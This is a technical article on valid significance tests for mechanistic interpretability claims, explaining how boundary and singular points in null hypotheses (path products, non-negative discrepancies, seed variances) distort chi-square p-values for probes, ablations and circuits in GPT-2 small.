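# Valid statistical tests for interpretability claims when the null hypothesis has singular or boundary points

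## Probes, ablations and circuits, and the chi-square rule behind their tests

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs, including which parts carry which information and which parts perform a given task. Researchers may report that a small classifier can read a concept from the network's internal values, that removing a component damages performance, or that a handful of components accounts for a whole behaviour. They base these claims on a finite number of inputs, so they use significance tests to separate real effects from chance.

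Most tests of claims about probes, ablations and circuits use the chi-square or normal distribution to convert a measurement into a p-value. The theorem that justifies this conversion requires, among other things, that the null hypothesis, the set of possibilities the researcher wants to rule out, have a suitable shape. Where this set has an edge, a crossing or a cusp, the p-value can be wrong, and more data does not always fix it. We need to know which claims about neural networks have null hypotheses of this kind, and how far off their p-values are.

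### Looking inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is an early language model from OpenAI. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification. They chose it because it has a simple solution, which is to output the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They score the model by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model assigns to a possible next word before it turns scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them, but assigned that name an average probability of only 49%.

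At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to later ones.

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the activations. For example, a probe could use the activations at the last word to predict whether the repeated name was the first or the second in the sentence. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, compare this to fitting a regression and treat good predictions as evidence against the hypothesis that the activations and the property are independent. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

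Ablation tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes or replaces the component's activation and observes how the output changes. The crudest version sets the activation to zero, which can itself disrupt the model, since later parts of the network may rely on the component's average value as a constant. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the activation with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This erases information about which name a head was carrying and keeps what is common to all such sentences.

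Activation patching swaps in an activation from another run. In the usual design there is a clean prompt and a corrupted one, for example the same sentence with the other name repeated, and the researcher copies one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result as a recovery score,

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}},$$

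where $g$ is the logit difference in each run, and cuts the score off at 0 and 1. If the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0, the patch has recovered half of the behaviour. Path patching is a refinement by Wang and colleagues that changes what one component passes to certain others while leaving its remaining connections alone.

With these tools Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that they consider responsible for the behaviour. Some of its 26 attention heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Ablating everything outside the circuit runs it on its own, and faithfulness is how closely it then reproduces the full model. A common measure, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives for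 circuits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and it is zero for a perfect match and never negative.

### Null hypotheses and error rates

Suppose a researcher ablates one head to test whether it matters for the Mary-and-John task. Let $\mu$ be the average drop in logit difference over all the sentences that the templates can generate. The null hypothesis is $\mu = 0$. The set of parameter values that a null hypothesis allows is called the null set, and here it contains only zero. The p-value is the probability, assuming the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A test at the 5% level rejects the null when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

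A test can make two kinds of error. It can reject a true null, and the largest probability of this over all parameter values in the null set is the test's size. It can also fail to reject a false null, and the probability of avoiding this error is the test's power. A test is liberal if it rejects true nulls more often than its stated level, and conservative if it rejects them less often. Liberal tests produce false discoveries, while conservative tests miss real effects. If the null hypothesis is that a circuit is faithful, a conservative test lets defective circuits pass.

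Using no test at all is worse. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that some small set of heads carries the answer in more than a given share of cases. They made the claim false by setting the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate. They then judged the claim from the estimated success rates alone, as researchers often do now. They wrongly accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate set, and 16% of the time with 2,000.

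A test can be valid and still use the wrong null hypothesis for the researcher's question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a sentiment probe on the language model BERT, whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. The probe did better than guessing on 300 film-review sentences. This result need not involve a statistical error, because a random network's activations still depend on the input, so the null of independence is false. But activations can carry information about sentiment without the network having learned the concept. This problem comes from the choice of null, whereas the problems at boundary and singular points can arise even when the null is the one the researcher intended.

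### Wilks's rule

Most tests in practice use one of two statistics. The first, the Wald statistic, is the squared estimate of the tested quantity divided by its estimated variance. In an invented example, ablating a head on 400 independently drawn prompts lowers the logit difference by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. The estimated variance of the average is then 4/400 = 0.01, and the Wald statistic is 0.09/0.01 = 9.

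The likelihood ratio statistic starts from the log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)$, the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the model assigns to the data when its parameters are $\theta$. It is twice the gap between the best value overall, $\ell_{\text{all}}$, and the best value inside the null set, $\ell_{\text{null}}$:

$$\text{LR} = 2\,(\ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{\text{null}}).$$

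If the drops are normal with a known standard deviation of 2, this too comes to 9.

To turn 9 into a p-value, we need to know how large the statistic tends to be when the null is true. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that when the null is true, the likelihood ratio statistic in large samples follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of terms, called the degrees of freedom, is the dimension of the full parameter space minus the dimension of the null set. The Wald statistic has the same limit in regular models. With one degree of freedom, the 5% cutoff is 3.84, and a value of 9 has a p-value of about 0.003.

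Brazzale and Mameli (2023), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, explain the chi-square rule for a single parameter. Near its peak $\hat\theta$, the log-likelihood is approximately a parabola, so the test statistic is approximately the curvature at the peak times $(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^2$, where $\theta_0$ is the true value. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is normally distributed around $\theta_0$ with variance equal to one over that curvature. The product is therefore the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

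For this to work, the true value must lie in the interior of the allowed parameters, so that the estimate can fall on any side of it. A true variance of zero fails this condition because no variance can be negative. The peak must also curve in every direction, which means that the Fisher information matrix must be invertible. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of the data responds to a small change in the parameters. When the matrix is not invertible, *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) explains, tiny parameter changes in some direction do not produce detectable changes in the distribution. With several parameters, the null set must also look like a flat line, plane or higher-dimensional flat close to the true point. A point where it does is called a regular point.

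Brazzale and Mameli list other requirements and give a small example of what happens when one is violated. In the example, waiting times follow an exponential distribution with rate 1 but start at an unknown moment $\theta$ instead of at zero. Which observations are possible then depends on the parameter, which violates one of the requirements. The likelihood ratio statistic for $\theta$ has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom instead of the one given by Wilks's rule. A test that uses the cutoff of 3.84 therefore rejects a true null about 15% of the time instead of 5%, at every sample size.

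### A line, the end of a half-line, and two crossing lines

The geometric condition is easiest to see in a plane. *Likelihood ratio tests and singularities* (Drton, 2009) uses pairs of measurements with independent normal noise of variance one. We can take the two unknown means to be the effects $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of ablating two heads. The likelihood ratio statistic is then the sample size times the squared distance in the plane from the observed average to the nearest point of the null set.

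Suppose the null hypothesis is that the second head has no effect, whatever the first one does. The null set is then the horizontal axis. The distance to a line depends only on the noise perpendicular to it, so the statistic is the square of a single normal variable and Wilks's rule is correct.

Now let the null add that the first head's effect is not negative. Half of the line disappears, and what remains is a half-line that starts at the origin. If the true point is well inside the half-line, nothing has changed. If the true point is the origin, about half of the samples land on the side where the line is missing. Their nearest null point is the end itself, and the noise in both directions counts towards the distance. The statistic is then larger than the rule expects, and the test is liberal. The origin is a boundary point. (An edge can also belong to the allowed parameters and not just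 to the null set, as with the variance of zero, and there the chi-square rule typically errs in the conservative direction.)

Finally, suppose the null hypothesis is that at least one of the two heads has no effect, or $\mu_1\mu_2 = 0$. The null set consists of both axes, which cross at the origin. If the true point is far out on one axis, the sample is close to that axis alone, and the chi-square rule holds. If the true point is at the crossing, the distance from the sample to the null set is the distance to the nearer of two lines. This makes the distances smaller, so the test rejects less often than its stated level. The test's size, which is its worst-case rejection rate over the whole null set, can still be 5% because of the ordinary points on the axes. But the test loses power at the crossing and close to it. The origin is a singular point, meaning a point where the null set crosses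 itself, has a cusp or otherwise lacks an ordinary tangent space.

In all three pictures, the large-sample distribution of the likelihood ratio statistic depends on the tangent cone, the set of directions from which one can approach the true point while staying inside the null set. The cone is a full line in the first picture, a half-line in the second and a pair of lines in the third. Herman Chernoff showed in 1954 that under mild conditions the statistic behaves in large samples like the squared distance from a normal random point to this cone. Nearly every point of a typical null set is regular, but Drton points out that close to a singular point the chi-square approximation may need a very large sample to be accurate.

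### Which claims are affected

Some families of interpretability claims have null sets with edges or crossings, but many do not. The chi-square rule is safe for testing a mean effect over prompts on a fixed network. As Asiaee stresses, such a network is deterministic once the input and the intervention are given, so the only randomness comes from sampling them, and the target is an ordinary average. A drop in logit difference can be positive or negative, so zero lies in the interior of its range. Averages of bounded scores do not need the chi-square rule, because an inequality that Asiaee uses shows that 738 independent runs are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

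A singular network does not necessarily make an interpretability test unreliable. Neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular models, according to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), and *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) shows that their Fisher information is not invertible for a wide range of weights. Both results treat the weights as unknowns to be estimated from data. In most interpretability tests, the weights are known, and the unknowns are averages over prompts or the coefficients of a probe. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (Plummer, 2026) argues that testing remains possible even when the model is singular, as long as the hypothesis concerns something that the data distribution determines.

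The chi-square rule may fail for claims whose null hypothesis has singular or boundary points. An influence that passes from one head to another and on to the output vanishes if either link is zero, so its null set is a pair of crossing lines. A faithfulness discrepancy cannot fall below zero, so a perfect circuit lies on the boundary. Claims about the number of clusters or hidden units also involve unidentified parameters. For example, if a cluster has no members, its centre has no effect on the data. Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information*, treat such parameters together with boundary points and singular information, and note that mixture models, which describe data as coming from several clusters, can show all three at once.

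Their examples come from mixtures, change points and genetics. As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply the theory of singular nulls to interpretability tests. The closest is by He and colleagues, who find "edges" and "cliffs" in claims about circuits. They use these words for places where a reported quantity jumps, such as a circuit size going from two heads to three, and they cite neither Chernoff nor Drton. In a May 2026 review of high-dimensional statistics, Maleki and colleagues observe that many interpretability findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, and they call on statisticians to develop multiple-testing frameworks for validating circuits. They do not discuss the shape of the null set. Applying the theory to probes, ablations and circuits therefore means reasoning from established statistical results, not reporting others' findings.

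## Writing the claim as a null hypothesis and checking it for singular points

The chi-square rule depends on the shape of the null set, so we first have to turn a claim such as "this head matters" into a set of parameter values. Interpretability papers often leave this step incomplete. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) searched ten hand-picked papers for a section stating the assumptions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. None had one, though six discussed some assumptions in passing. A follow-up with 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders read only titles and abstracts.

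The check has four steps: stating what is random, writing down the null set, differentiating the constraint that defines it, and considering how close the true parameter value could be to a singular point.

### Step 1: Say what is random

A p-value is a probability, so something has to vary from one repetition of the experiment to the next. In most ablation studies, the prompts vary and the network stays fixed. Other choices lead to different null hypotheses.

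In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use different comparisons to test different claims about a circuit. To test whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, they compare the two on random prompts. To test whether a circuit is unusually faithful, they keep the task data the same and compare the circuit with 100 randomly sampled circuits. A circuit could pass the second test and fail the first, because outperforming most random circuits is much easier than matching the model.

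Labels can vary too. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the labels within each pair are interchangeable, and the test repeats the entire selection procedure under that null. The weights vary in the random-network comparisons that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. With $B$ random networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 networks are just enough to get a p-value below 0.05. If the claim is about what training usually produces, the training seeds vary, and 400 prompts run through one network count as a single observation.

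Once we know what is random, we can also tell whether singularities in the network's weights matter. Suppose we swap two hidden units in one layer of GPT-2 small, along with all their connections. This changes the weights but leaves every output the same. Symmetries like this help make neural networks singular, but they don't affect a test of a mean effect over prompts, because the swap doesn't change the measured drops in logit difference.

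A regular model can also have a singular null. In the earlier example of two ablation effects with $\mu_1\mu_2 = 0$, the Fisher information is invertible everywhere, but the null set has a singular point at the origin. Singular weights become a concern when the researcher estimates them from the data, as when fitting a probe with its own hidden units.

### Step 2: Write the parameter and the null set

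The distribution of the data must determine the parameter. Plummer illustrates this with a mixture of two normal clusters and the null hypothesis that cluster 1 has a larger mean than cluster 2. If we swap the names of the clusters, a true null becomes false but the data have the same distribution. Any test therefore rejects with the same probability in both cases, so its worst-case probabilities of the two kinds of error add up to at least one. In Plummer's simulations, the sum stayed close to one however large the sample was.

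A claim about "hidden unit 3" of a probe has the same defect, because we can renumber the units without changing any prediction. A claim about the rank of a regression matrix avoids this, because the distribution of the data determines the rank, which is the number of independent directions through which the inputs affect the outputs. Plummer's simulated test of the rank kept its error rate close to the stated level and gained power with more data, even though the regression model is singular.

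One informal claim can correspond to several nulls with different shapes. The simplest null for "this component matters" is $\mu = 0$. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) instead compares an ablation with other perturbations of the same size at the same place. We can write this null as $\mu_{\text{abl}} = \mu_{\text{pert}}$, where the parameters are the mean effects of the ablation and of the comparison perturbations. The null set is a diagonal line in the plane of these two means. It has no edges or crossings, so this more demanding null is no harder to test.

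The choice matters more for the claim that a circuit contains an unnecessary edge (a connection between two components). Shi and colleagues measure an edge's importance by the average absolute change in the task score when they remove it. This average cannot be negative, so zero is a boundary point. They add random paths to the circuit, assume that these paths are irrelevant, and remove edges from them for comparison, rather than testing for exactly zero. Their null is that in over 90% of comparisons, removing the original edge changes the score more than removing an added edge does. The unknown is now a proportion, which can fall on either side of 90%, and a binomial test applies.

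### Step 3: Differentiate the constraint

Most null sets are the solutions of an equation $g(\theta) = 0$. The gradient of $g$ is the list of its partial derivatives. If the gradient is not zero at a solution, the nearby solutions form a smooth curve or surface, and the point is regular. If the gradient is zero, the point may be singular.

If the null has several equations, we stack their gradients into a matrix called the Jacobian. Its rank is the number of independent rows, and the warning sign is a drop in this rank. Drton gives an example that we can read as a claim about three components with jointly normal activations. The claim is that components 1 and 2 are independent, both on their own and after we account for component 3. In terms of the covariances, this means $\sigma_{12} = 0$ and $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{23} = 0$. With the covariances in the order $\sigma_{12}, \sigma_{13}, \sigma_{23}$,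 the Jacobian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \sigma_{23} & \sigma_{13} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank is two unless $\sigma_{13}$ and $\sigma_{23}$ are both zero, in which case it drops to one. So the warning applies when component 3 is unrelated to both of the others.

A null hypothesis stated as an inequality also needs checking at its boundary, where the two sides are equal. Suppose the null is that ablating a head does not hurt performance, or $\mu \le 0$, where $\mu$ is the mean drop in performance. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, about half of all samples have a negative average drop, and their likelihood ratio statistic is zero because they fit the null perfectly. A test with the usual cutoff of 3.84 then rejects the null 2.5% of the time instead of 5%. Mitchell, Allman and Rhodes (2018), in *Hypothesis testing near singularities and boundaries*, work through the same situation for a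 coin that may be biased towards tails.

The chi-square rule can hold even when there is a warning. Drton gives the example $y^2 = x^4$, whose solutions are two parabolas that touch at the origin. The origin is a singular point, but both parabolas are tangent to the same horizontal line there, so the likelihood ratio statistic still has its usual chi-square distribution.

#### A crossing that no rewriting removes

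Let $a$ be the effect of one head on a second head, and $b$ the effect of the second head on the output. The claim that an influence travels along this path has the null hypothesis $ab = 0$. The gradient of $ab$ is $(b, a)$, which is nonzero when only one effect is zero, so those points are regular. The only singular point is $a = b = 0$, where the gradient vanishes.

The origin is a singular point of the null set whichever equation we use to describe the set. Drton's definition of a singular point considers every polynomial that is zero on the whole null set, not just the one we wrote. Any polynomial that is zero on both axes must be a multiple of $ab$, say $h \cdot ab$. By the product rule, its gradient is $h \cdot (b, a) + ab \cdot \nabla h$, which is zero at the origin for every $h$.

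The effect on a Wald test is large. If the two estimates are independent and each has variance $1/n$, the Wald statistic for $ab = 0$ is

$$W = \frac{n\,\hat a^2\,\hat b^2}{\hat a^2 + \hat b^2}.$$

In large samples, $W$ has the usual chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom when exactly one effect is zero, but is distributed as one quarter of such a variable when both are zero. Glonek proved the latter result in 1993, and Drton and Xiao note in *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) that it holds even if the two estimates are correlated. A test with a cutoff of 3.84 therefore rejects only about 0.009% of the time when both effects are zero.

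#### A vanishing gradient at a regular point

Now suppose we ablate a head and record the average change in the logits of $p$ different names. Let $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_p)$ be the true average changes. A researcher may summarise them in one number, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_p^2$, and test whether it is zero. The gradient, $2\delta$, vanishes at $\delta = 0$. This looks like the same problem as before, but worse in one respect, because $\delta = 0$ is the only point in the null set.

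But a single point is a flat of dimension zero, with no edge, crossing or cusp. The polynomials $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_p$ are also zero on this null set, and their Jacobian is the identity matrix, which has full rank. So we should write the null as $\delta = 0$. If the estimates are independent with variance $1/n$, the statistic is $n\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2$ and the ordinary chi-square test with $p$ degrees of freedom is correct.

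If we leave the constraint in its squared form, the Wald statistic is a quarter of the correct one. Dufour, Renault and Zinde-Walsh (2013) derive this in *Wald tests when restrictions are locally singular* and point out that the test can reject too often or too rarely. Because the constraint is a single equation, we might use one degree of freedom and a cutoff of 3.84. The test then rejects a true null 0.009% of the time with one logit and 76% of the time with 20. With eight logits the rate is 5.2%, because the small statistic and the low cutoff nearly cancel.

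Redundant equations can make the Wald test even less reliable. In another example from Dufour and colleagues, the null is $\theta_1^2 = 0$ together with $\theta_1\theta_2^2 = 0$. Both equations hold exactly when $\theta_1 = 0$, so the null set is an ordinary straight line. But if $\theta_2$ is not zero, the Wald statistic grows in proportion to the sample size, and with enough data the test always rejects the true null.

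The likelihood ratio statistic is useful here because it depends only on the null set, not on the equation we choose for it. Rewriting $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = 0$ as $\delta = 0$ changes the Wald statistic but not the likelihood ratio statistic. We still have to count the degrees of freedom from the dimension of the null set, which gives $p$, not from the number of equations.

The repair is harder when the unknown is a whole function rather than a short list of averages. Suppose the null is that two scores are independent, and we measure their dependence by mutual information, which is zero under independence and positive otherwise. Hudson (2023), in *Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures at the boundary*, explains why the usual normal approximation fails when the null is true. A non-negative quantity is at its minimum when it equals zero, so its derivative is usually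 zero there, and the term that would make the estimate approximately normal disappears. The remaining terms can shrink slowly and have a distribution that is hard to work out.

We can often avoid the problem by not using such an approximation. Shi and colleagues test whether the full model's score is independent of its score after they remove a circuit. They use a different non-negative measure of dependence and get its null distribution by shuffling how the scores are paired. If the prompts are independent draws, every shuffle is equally likely under the null, so the p-value is valid even though zero dependence is a boundary point.

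### Step 4: Ask whether the truth could lie there

A singular point matters only if the true parameter value could be at or near it, and what counts as near depends on the standard error. Mitchell and colleagues studied this for null hypotheses about evolutionary trees. One of their null sets is a half-line, and the other is three half-lines that meet at a point. They calculated how far the true value must be from the endpoint or meeting point for the chi-square distribution to give every probability to within half a percentage point. The distances were 1.84 standard errors for the half-line and 2.74 for the three half-lines. For an accuracy one hundred times finer, they were 3.28 and 4.40.

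These thresholds are specific to their two shapes, but they suggest that about three standard errors is a reasonable margin. In the path example, suppose that $a = 0$, $b = 0.1$ and the standard deviation across prompts is 2. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, so the true point is one standard error from the crossing. With 3,600 prompts, it is three standard errors away. If $b$ were 0.01, the same margin would require 360,000 prompts. This is why Mitchell and colleagues stress that no sample size is large enough for every point in the null set, unless we know in advance how far the true point is from the singular point.

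We also have only an estimate of the true value, and an estimate three standard errors from zero could easily come from a true value one or two standard errors away. To be fairly confident that the true value is at least three standard errors from zero, we would want an estimate about five away.

Small effects are common in interpretability. The circuit for the Mary-and-John task leaves out 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and many pairs of the omitted heads probably have both $a$ and $b$ close to zero on that task. Shi and colleagues added edges at random to one small circuit and found that nearly all of them had an effect of about zero. A researcher who screens many paths should therefore expect most of them to be near the crossing.

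A real effect can also be harder to detect near a singular point. In a regular problem, halving an effect multiplies the data needed to detect it by four. Plummer notes that near a singular point, the distributions under the two hypotheses can become similar much faster as the effect shrinks. If the distance between them shrinks with the square of the effect, halving the effect multiplies the data needed by 16.

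### Nine claims and their nulls

The table applies the check to nine kinds of claim. Its last column gives the error of an ordinary chi-square or normal test when the true value is at the problem point. For the claim that two circuits are equal, the parameter is the probability $P$ that one circuit outscores the other on a random prompt. Shi and colleagues allow a tolerance and use the null that $P$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If equality means identical outputs on every prompt, the claim belongs in the row for non-negative discrepancies.

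| Claim | Null | Type | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean effect: an ablation changes the average logit difference | $\mu = 0$ | Regular point | None in large samples |
| Non-negative discrepancy: a circuit's output differs from the model's | $D = 0$ | Boundary point with a degenerate statistic; regular if we can rewrite it as $\delta = 0$ for a finite list of averages | Either, depending on the estimator and the number of dimensions |
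| Variance across seeds: an effect differs between training runs | $\sigma^2 = 0$ | Boundary point of the allowed parameters | Conservative |
| Path product: an influence passes through two links | $ab = 0$ | Singular point where both links are zero; regular elsewhere | Conservative at and near the crossing |
| Rank of a subspace: a feature needs more than $r$ dimensions | rank $\le r$ | Singular points where the rank is below $r$; regular at rank $r$ | Usually conservative below rank $r$ |
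| Hidden units in a probe: one more unit improves the fit | Output weight of the extra unit is zero | Unidentified parameters: the extra unit's input weights | Liberal if we count one degree of freedom |
| Number of clusters: the data contain $k+1$ clusters and not $k$ | Share of the extra cluster is zero | Boundary point with an unidentified parameter: the extra cluster's centre | Either; often liberal if the search for a centre is wide |
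| Independence of two scores: the scores are related | Dependence is zero | Boundary point with a degenerate statistic | Either; none with a valid permutation test |
| Equality of two circuits: one outperforms the other | $P = 1/2$ | Regular point; with a tolerance, the ends of the interval are boundary points | None in large samples; with a tolerance, conservative inside the interval |

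## Working out the null distribution at an edge, a crossing or a cusp

The table gives the direction of each error but not its size, which depends on the distribution of the likelihood ratio statistic when the true value is the problem point. Chernoff's 1954 result gives this distribution, and Drton showed that the result covers every null set defined by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. We can then calculate how often a test with the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84 rejects a true null.

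### From the null set to its tangent cone

Suppose the true value $\theta_0$ lies in the null set and we have $n$ independent observations. Estimation errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so we magnify the neighbourhood of $\theta_0$ by $\sqrt{n}$ to stop them from vanishing. As $n$ grows, the magnified error of the unrestricted estimate converges in distribution to $\bar Z$, a normal variable with mean zero and covariance matrix $I^{-1}$, where $I$ is the Fisher information matrix for one observation. The log-likelihood approaches a quadratic function that peaks at $\bar Z$, and the magnified null set approaches the tangent cone $T$.

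The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the drop from the peak to the best point in the null set, so its limit is

$$\min_{\tau \in T}\,(\bar Z-\tau)^{\top} I\,(\bar Z-\tau).$$

This is the squared distance from the draw to the cone, scaled by the noise in each direction. If we rescale the axes so that the noise has unit variance in every direction, it becomes the ordinary squared distance from a standard normal draw $Z$ to the rescaled cone. When the cone is a flat of dimension $d$ in a $k$-dimensional space, the squared distance is the sum of the squares of $k-d$ independent standard normal coordinates, which gives Wilks's rule.

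The theorem requires Chernoff regularity, which means that every direction in the tangent cone is the starting direction of a path inside the null set. The set consisting of 0 and the values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on violates this condition. Its tangent cone at 0 is a half-line, but no path inside the set leads away from 0. The magnified set looks the same each time $n$ quadruples but changes in between, so neither the set nor the distribution of the statistic converges as $n$ grows.

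Finitely many polynomials cannot produce such a pattern. Drton adapts a known result about curves to prove that every tangent direction of a null set defined by polynomials is tangent to a smooth curve inside the set. The nulls for a mean effect, a product of two links and the rank of a matrix are defined by polynomials, so we don't need to check the geometric condition for them.

We have to check that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, so several corrupted versions of the same prompt can't count as separate observations. The density must also change smoothly with the parameters, the Fisher information must be invertible, and the estimates must converge to the truth both with and without the null's restriction. Normal models with unknown means satisfy these conditions, as do counts of outcomes that all have positive probability. Ekvall and colleagues show that if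 some parameters are unidentified, the limit changes, typically to the largest of a family of such statistics, one for each value of those parameters.

Like Wilks's rule, the theorem excludes true values at the edge of the allowed parameters, such as a variance of zero. Brazzale and Mameli credit Self and Liang (1987) with the extension to this case. The extension uses two cones, $T_0$ for the null set and $T_1$ for the allowed parameters. The limit is the squared distance from $Z$ to the rescaled $T_0$ minus its squared distance to the rescaled $T_1$.

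### An edge of the allowed parameters

Suppose we want to know whether an ablation effect varies between training seeds. The null is $\sigma^2 = 0$, and the allowed values are the half-line $\sigma^2 \ge 0$. If $Z$ is negative, the best allowed value is zero, which is also the null value, and the statistic is zero. If $Z$ is positive, the statistic is $Z^2$. Each happens half of the time, so the limiting distribution is

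$$\tfrac12\chi^2_0 + \tfrac12\chi^2_1,$$

where $\chi^2_0$ stands for a value that is always zero and the subscript 1 gives the degrees of freedom. This notation describes a mixture: we toss a fair coin to decide which distribution to draw from.

With a cutoff of 3.84, we therefore reject a true null 2.5% of the time. To reject it 5% of the time, we need the cutoff that an ordinary $\chi^2_1$ variable exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71. The same mixture applies to the null $\mu \le 0$ when the true mean effect is exactly zero.

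Brazzale and Mameli work through the case of two parameters that cannot be negative and whose estimates are independent. When both parameters are zero under the null, a normal draw lands in each quadrant of the plane with probability one quarter. Only positive coordinates contribute to the likelihood ratio statistic, so both contribute in one quadrant, one contributes in each of two others, and neither contributes in the last. The statistic's limiting distribution is therefore $\tfrac14\chi^2_0+\tfrac12\chi^2_1+\tfrac14\chi^2_2$. The usual 5% cutoff for two degrees of freedom, 5.99, rejects a true null about 2.0% of the time, and the correct cutoff is 4.23.

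Such mixtures, called chi-bar-square distributions, typically arise when the cone is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Their weights depend on the cone's shape after rescaling, so correlation between the estimates affects the weights by changing the angle of the quadrant. Formulas for the weights become awkward with more than a few boundary parameters, but we can simulate the distribution by drawing normal vectors and computing their distances to the cones.

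The limit also assumes many independent units, which here are the seeds. Suppose we train five networks and run many prompts through each, with normal noise. We can calculate that, when the null is true, the statistic is zero about 71% of the time instead of half, and even the corrected cutoff of 2.71 rejects only 1.6% of the time. For linear models with one such variance, Crainiceanu and Ruppert derived the exact distribution for any sample size in 2004. Brazzale and Mameli note that simulating this distribution is faster than running a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new data sets.

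### Two crossing lines

If both effects are zero in the earlier two-head null $\mu_1\mu_2=0$, the tangent cone is the pair of axes itself. With independent estimates, the statistic is the smaller of $Z_1^2$ and $Z_2^2$. It exceeds 3.84 only if both squares do, so the rejection rate is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$.

Estimates from the same prompts are usually correlated, so rescaling tilts the axes towards each other. The rejection rate at the crossing is about 0.9% if the correlation is 0.5 and about 2.7% if it is 0.87. As the correlation approaches one, the axes merge and the rate rises to 5%.

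At the crossing, a cutoff of 1.48 gives a 5% rejection rate if the estimates are independent. But if only one of the heads has no effect and the true point is far from the crossing, this cutoff rejects the true null 22% of the time. We cannot be certain from the data which case we are in, so the test has to use the larger cutoff, 3.84, and lose some power.

In more complicated nulls, only part of the statistic behaves unusually. An example is the earlier null for three components, $\sigma_{12}=0$ together with $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{23}=0$. Three variances and three covariances describe the data, and the null set has dimension four, so the usual rule gives two degrees of freedom. Drton shows that if all three components are independent, the limit is instead

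$$W_{12}+\min(W_{13},W_{23}),$$

where the three $W$s are independent $\chi^2_1$ variables. The first equation contributes its ordinary term, and only the second produces a minimum. The usual cutoff of 5.99 then rejects about 1.9% of the time, a much smaller error than at a crossing alone.

Minima of this kind arise whenever several smooth sheets of the null set pass through the same point. The angles between the sheets can depend on unknown parameters. In Drton's example of four variables with a feedback loop, the connection strengths and noise variances determine the angle, so no single table of cutoffs is exact for all true values of these parameters.

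### A cusp, and a half-line inside the null set

The curve $\mu_2^2=\mu_1^3$ has a cusp at the origin. Its two arms both leave the origin in the direction of the positive $\mu_1$ axis, so the tangent cone is that half-line. When $Z_1$ is positive, the squared distance to the cone is $Z_2^2$. When $Z_1$ is negative, the nearest point is the origin and the squared distance is $Z_1^2+Z_2^2$. The limit is

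$$\tfrac12\chi^2_1+\tfrac12\chi^2_2.$$

At the cusp, the null distribution of the test statistic is an equal mixture of $\chi^2_1$ and $\chi^2_2$. A $\chi^2_1$ variable exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and a $\chi^2_2$ variable about 14.7% of the time, so a test with that cutoff rejects a true null 9.8% of the time. The correct cutoff for a 5% test is 5.14.

None of the nine claims in the table has a cusp, but the same half-line appeared earlier as the null that the second head has no effect and the first head's effect is not negative. If neither head has an effect, the test again rejects 9.8% of the time, because the sign restriction nearly doubles the error rate.

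The result is different if the sign restriction applies to all allowed parameters, as when the first parameter is a variance. A negative $Z_1$ then adds $Z_1^2$ to both distances, and the two terms cancel. This leaves $Z_2^2$, so the ordinary test is correct. This requires the two estimates to be independent. Brazzale and Mameli cite work by Sinha and colleagues (2012) showing that ignoring the boundary can make a test liberal when the parameter at the edge is not the one we are testing. We therefore cannot assume that an edge always makes a test conservative.

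Within one null set, p-values can be too small at some points and too large at others. Drton simulated tests of the hypothesis that a single hidden cause explains all the correlations among four measurements, with 1,000 observations per data set. The p-values were too small when the hidden cause affected only two of the measurements, and too large when it affected only one, which left the measurements uncorrelated.

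### Bounding a p-value without finding the exact cone

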